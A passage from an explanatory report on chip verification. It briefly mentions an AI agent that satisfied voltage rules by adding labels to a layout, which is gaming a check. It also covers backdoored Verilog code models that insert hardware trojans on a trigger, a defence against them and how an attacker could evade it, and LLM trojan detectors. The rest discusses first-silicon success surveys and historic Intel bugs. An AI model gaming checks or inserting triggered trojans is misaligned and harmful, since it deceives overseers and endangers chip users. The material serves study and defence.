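| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 41.7% | 17.9% | 94% | 18–20% |
| CodeV-R1 | 57.1% | 29.5% | 68% | 16–20% |
| Code Llama 13B | 35.9% | 21.2% | 93% | 18–23% |

A different retraining technique reduced the attack rate for the smallest model to 9%, which is still far too high for a model that writes security hardware. CodeV-R1 also never regained its original ability, reaching at most 31.4% on VerilogEval. The attack rates are estimates because a language model judged whether each design contained a trojan. Manual inspection confirmed over 90% of the judgments examined. Most of the remaining trojans changed the circuit's function, so a proof could catch them wherever a trusted reference exists.

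Yang and colleagues' defence doesn't require retraining. A small second model reduces each request to its functional requirements, such as the width of a counter. The main model then predicts each next word from both the full and the reduced request, and when the two predictions differ strongly, the system favours the one from the reduced request. This lowered the attack rate to 2.2% on VerilogEval and 1.4% on ResBench without reducing average testbench scores. The defence relies on the trigger being in wording that doesn't affect the circuit's function, so an attacker who tied the trigger to a functional requirement could get past this step.

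### Language models as trojan detectors

Language models have become much better at recognising trojans in RTL. In 2023, *LLM for SoC Security* reported that GPT-3.5 found none in 275 blind tests, but GPT-4 did much better. Xiao and colleagues trained detectors on the internal representations of Verilog models and tested them on 4,407 modules, about 80% of which contained a trojan that GPT-4.1 had inserted. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of trojans found.

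| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GNN4TJ (graph network on RTL) | 66% | 20% |
| TrojanSAINT (graph network on netlists) | 84% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 99% | 94% |
| TrojanLoC, a typical version | 99% | 99% |

The graph networks also couldn't process 14% and 21% of the designs.

The 99% precision depends on how common trojans were in the test. It implies that TrojanLoC flagged roughly 4% of the clean modules. If only one module in 1,000 contained a trojan, TrojanLoC would find about ten trojans in 10,000 modules and raise about 400 false alarms. It can at least shorten the review by ranking suspicious lines, and it consistently ranked the true trojan lines in the top 3–5%.

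Newer models can have even higher false-alarm rates when they review code for ordinary bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules, one module at a time. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected anywhere from 1.8% (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 58.8% (GPT-4.1) of the correct ones. Common reasons for these false alarms included misapplied Verilog rules and requirements that weren't in the specification.

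Mahmud also found that artificial bugs were easier to detect than real ones. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Xiao and colleagues' detectors were trained on trojans that a single model wrote on request, so they may also do worse against an attacker who writes trojans differently and tests them against the detector first.

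## Bugs that reach silicon despite formal verification

Ordinary mistakes reach finished chips far more often than known trojans do. The longest-running count of these mistakes comes from a survey of engineers by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, which also measured how many teams use AI. Siemens asks how many versions of its chip a team had to manufacture before production could begin. A team that needed only one version achieved "first-silicon success".

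### How often the first version works

In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success. The earlier figures below come from Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017), *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, and *Part 12*, a post on the 2022 results.

| Year | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 33% |
| 2018 | 26% |
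| 2020 | 32% |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14.4% |
| 2026 | 5% |

Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs. If nearly all 320 answered the question, 5% is about 16 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 8%. The fall since 2024 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a change in who took part could explain some of it.

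In 2024, Siemens changed how it recruits survey participants. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 they came from industry lists, including the members of Siemens' own training site. Since 2024, a company that supplies survey participants has recruited them and screened them for relevant experience. Siemens warns against treating figures from before and after the change as equivalent, so the fall from 24% to 14.4% may be partly an effect of the new method. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* for 2024 still describes the old method.

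The 2024 and 2026 surveys are easier to compare because they used the same method. But many participants skipped certain questions in 2024, and the 2026 group included a particularly large number of people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to verify.

The answers are also self-reported, and several engineers on one chip could each report the same failure. Some respins are planned. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. A team that planned a respin from the start can't report first-silicon success, however good its first version was.

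Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits if engineers find these numbers alarming. Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* that a Siemens executive cited the 14% figure while presenting the company's new AI-based tools.

Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who writes up the study, is more cautious. Foster considers a shortage of engineers, poor methods, tight schedules, larger designs and too little automation, and concludes that the data don't support any single explanation. The study can't establish causes because many things changed at once. A year earlier, though, Foster wrote in a Siemens post that companies designing their own chips for the first time tend to underestimate verification, and that this was one of the biggest contributors to the decline.

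### What causes respins

The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) lists 14 types of flaw, and participants can choose more than one for each respin. According to SemiWiki, logic or functional flaws came first in 2022, followed by analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work).

*Analog surges as cause of IC respins* (Dempsey, 2020) reports that analog circuits contributed to 41% of respins in 2020, almost twice the share in 2018. Logic flaws ranked first, so their share must have been larger. Safety features contributed to 11% and security features to 10%. Analog problems also affected less advanced chips. In 2022, processes of 7 nanometres or below accounted for only about 16% of the cases, and nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates needed a respin because of analog problems.

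Other causes have become more common, while logic flaws have held steady or declined. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* reports that functional and clocking flaws became less common between 2012 and 2018, and attributes the lower success rate to timing, voltage drop and mixed-signal problems. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that flaws in yield, reliability, safety and security were rising by 2024. In 2026, survey participants also reported firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, as a contributor.

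In the Siemens survey, design errors are the most common cause of logic flaws, followed by changed, incorrect or incomplete specifications. Reused and purchased blocks cause fewer. Schirrmeister says that 70% of respins are "design errors due to changes in the spec", but the survey treats design errors and specification changes as separate causes, so it isn't clear what the 70% measures.

### Which flaws a proof could have caught

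The table sorts the survey's types of flaw by what each method can detect in principle.

| Flaw | Equivalence checking | Property verification |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or function | If the error entered after a correct reference design | If someone wrote the right rule and the proof finished |
| Clocking | Rarely | Some errors in how clock domains exchange data |
| Analog tuning, mixed-signal interface | No | Only errors on the digital side |
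| Slow or fast paths, crosstalk, voltage drop | No | No |
| Power consumption | No | Only logic errors, such as a block that never switches off |
| Yield, reliability | No | No |
| Firmware | No | Only errors in the hardware it controls |
| Safety feature | As for logic | As for logic |
| Security feature | If the error entered after a trusted reference design | If the engineer defined the secret and what an attacker can see |

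Equivalence checking and property checking can both catch design errors, but not a mistake in the specification that the reference design or properties came from. If the specification changes, the old properties may still pass on the old design, and somebody has to notice that both are out of date.

These distinctions can't be turned into percentages because Siemens records the type of flaw, but not whether anyone had tried to prove the faulty block correct, which constraints they used or whether the proof was inconclusive. The shares for each type of flaw also overlap, so adding them would count some respins twice. In the 2020 figures, analog tuning contributed to 41% of respins, so perfect proofs of all the digital logic could have prevented at most 59%. The true share must be lower, because timing, power and manufacturing problems caused some of the rest.

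Some faults appear only in mass production. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) describes a timing problem that engineers identified during production of a chip for a particle detector. They had ordered wafers expecting more than 90% of the chips to be fully functional. All the chips on a wafer have the same netlist, so no proof about the netlist can distinguish working chips from faulty ones.

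### The Pentium division fault

The most famous bug to reach silicon made Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, sometimes divide incorrectly. *Accepted proofs* (2023) recounts that the mathematician Thomas Nicely found the error in June 1994 while computing a constant in number theory to high precision.

The Pentium worked out a quotient one digit at a time, as in long division, but in base 4 and with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At each step it used the leading bits of the remainder r and the divisor d to look up the next digit q in a table. It then calculated the new remainder:

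```
r_new = 4 × r − q × d
```

The remainder must stay between −2/3 and 2/3 of the divisor. The later digits can contribute at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3, so they can't make up for a larger remainder.

Five entries in the table contained 0 where they should have contained 2. Suppose the remainder is 0.66 × d, just inside the limit, and the processor looks up one of those entries:

```
correct digit 2:    4 × 0.66d − 2d  =  0.64d     within the limit
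faulty digit 0:     4 × 0.66d − 0   =  2.64d     far outside it
```

From then on, the quotient is wrong. In one well-known example, a Pentium computed 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

Random tests were unlikely to find the fault, which Intel estimated affected about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. A proof only needs to show that if the remainder is within the limit at the start of a division step, it is still within the limit at the end. This is an inductive invariant, like those used in sequential equivalence checking, and the check fails at any of the five bad entries that a remainder can reach. There are few cases to consider because the table uses only a few leading bits.

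This bug escaped testing rather than formal proof. According to the *Report of the HPC Correctness Summit, Jan 25--26, 2017, Washington, DC* (2017), all the major chipmakers adopted formal analysis of floating-point hardware after the Pentium fault. As a result, Intel later used proof in place of most simulation for the Core i7's arithmetic units. Intel resisted a recall until IBM refused to ship computers containing the chip, and *Computational Logic* (2017) puts the eventual cost at $475 million.

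### A wrong address in a recent processor

Processor makers publish lists of errata, the known faults in chips they have already sold. *ISAAC* (2025) counts more than 2,600 for Intel and AMD processors. Erratum ADL001 affects Intel's 12th-generation Core processors, which came out in 2021, long after Intel had begun proving its arithmetic units correct.

When one of these processors runs an instruction from the older x87 floating-point set, it records the address of the data the instruction used. Software can read this record to work out what caused an error. Under rare conditions, the processor records the wrong address. A proof that an adder or multiplier gives correctly rounded results wouldn't find this fault, because it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

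An engineer could write a property requiring the saved address to match the last relevant instruction. Intel doesn't appear to have disclosed whether anyone did. The bug may have escaped because nobody wrote the property, a constraint excluded the conditions that trigger it, or the proof didn't finish. *ISAAC* attributes such errata to rare interactions between control logic, privilege modes and seldom-used instructions. These interactions involve much more of the processor than a single arithmetic unit does, which makes a full proof harder.

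Intel didn't recall these processors, and no public estimate of the cost seems to exist. Most individual errata probably cost little, because software can avoid triggering them or almost no program depends on the affected feature. The number of errata is therefore a poor measure of the harm bugs do.

### A transistor at the wrong voltage

A third Intel fault came from connecting a sound component to the wrong power supply. In January 2011 Intel stopped shipping Cougar Point, a support chip that connected its new Core processors to disks and other devices, because some of the disk connections could deteriorate over months or years of use.

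Intel traced the problem to a transistor in the circuit that supplied a clock to those connections. The transistor's thin insulating layer was suited to a low voltage, but the design applied a higher one. Current leaked through the layer, and the leakage grew over time. The chip had passed tests by Intel and computer makers because the fault hadn't yet developed. Intel expected to spend $700 million on repairs and replacements and to lose $300 million in sales.

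Intel hasn't published a list of what it proved about Cougar Point, but no proof about the chip's logic could have ruled out this fault. Equivalence checking treats a transistor as a switch, and the faulty transistor switched correctly when new. The relevant check compares each transistor's voltage rating with the voltage the design applies to it. This check works only if the recorded voltages are right, and the same is true of the voltage rules that one agent satisfied by adding labels to a layout.

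### Are the proofs failing, or is there more to prove?

Foster suggests that the amount teams must verify may have outgrown what they traditionally count as verification. On this view, falling first-silicon success doesn't mean that the proofs are getting worse. Survey figures from Foster, SemiWiki and Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule* show custom chips taking on more functions:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
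|---|---|---|---|
| At least one embedded processor | 68% | 74% | 84% |
| Security features | 54% | 58% | 83% |
| First-silicon success | 32% | 24% | 14.4% |

The largest jump was in security features, and it coincided with the change in recruitment. Between 2020 and 2022, when the method stayed the same, both features became only slightly more common, but first-silicon success fell by a quarter. Size alone is not a good explanation either, because Siemens found in both 2014 and 2016 that smaller designs were less likely to succeed first time.

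Teams may also have less time for each chip. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, without hiring enough people to match.

Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can fail when hardware, software and power management interact, even if every block is correct and every formal property passes. This is a good reason not to read the respin rate as a failure rate for proofs, or any rise in the success rate as confirmation that proofs work.

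### Comparing verified and unverified designs

A direct test would compare the number of bugs found in silicon in formally verified blocks with the number in similar blocks that engineers had only simulated. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a large set of commercial chips. Bormann's report on completely verified modules is the closest evidence, but it has no comparison group.

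The surveys compare whole projects instead. In 2016, projects that used more advanced verification techniques were more likely to achieve first-silicon success, and in 2024, those that used formal verification reported fewer respins. But companies that can afford formal specialists may also have more experienced designers and better testbenches. The researchers can't tell how well a team used a technique, so a team that proved only a few trivial properties could count as a formal user.

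Sigasi, which also sells design tools, notes that the use of formal property checking on custom chips has grown by about 5.8% a year while first-silicon success has fallen. This trend gives the opposite impression, that property checking doesn't help, but it is no more reliable, since teams may be adopting it because their designs have become harder.

Bug counts from before manufacture don't show how many bugs will reach silicon either. *Functional Verification for Endcap Concentrator ASICs in the High-Granularity Calorimeter Upgrade* (2024) describes two related chips for a particle detector at CERN. The team's simulations exposed 216 functional bugs in one and 44 in the other. The team attributes the lower number to a more mature specification and to earlier fixes in the parts the chips shared. Neither chip had shown any major problem in extensive tests after manufacture, so a carefully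 simulated design can also work first time.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a simple way to decide whether an extra check saves more time than it takes. The expected delivery time is the time for the first attempt, plus the delay from each possible respin multiplied by its probability. If a respin takes 20 weeks and has a 60% chance of being needed, it adds 12 weeks on average. A proof that takes four weeks and cuts that chance to 30% reduces the average delay to ten weeks, including the time for the proof. If the proof cuts the chance only to 50%, the average delay is 14 weeks, two weeks longer than without the proof.

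The paper doesn't supply real probabilities, and it states that the formula can't show whether current AI agents reduce respins. It proposes testing this by tracking projects over time, applying the same acceptance checks to AI-generated and human designs, and recording every respin and escaped bug.
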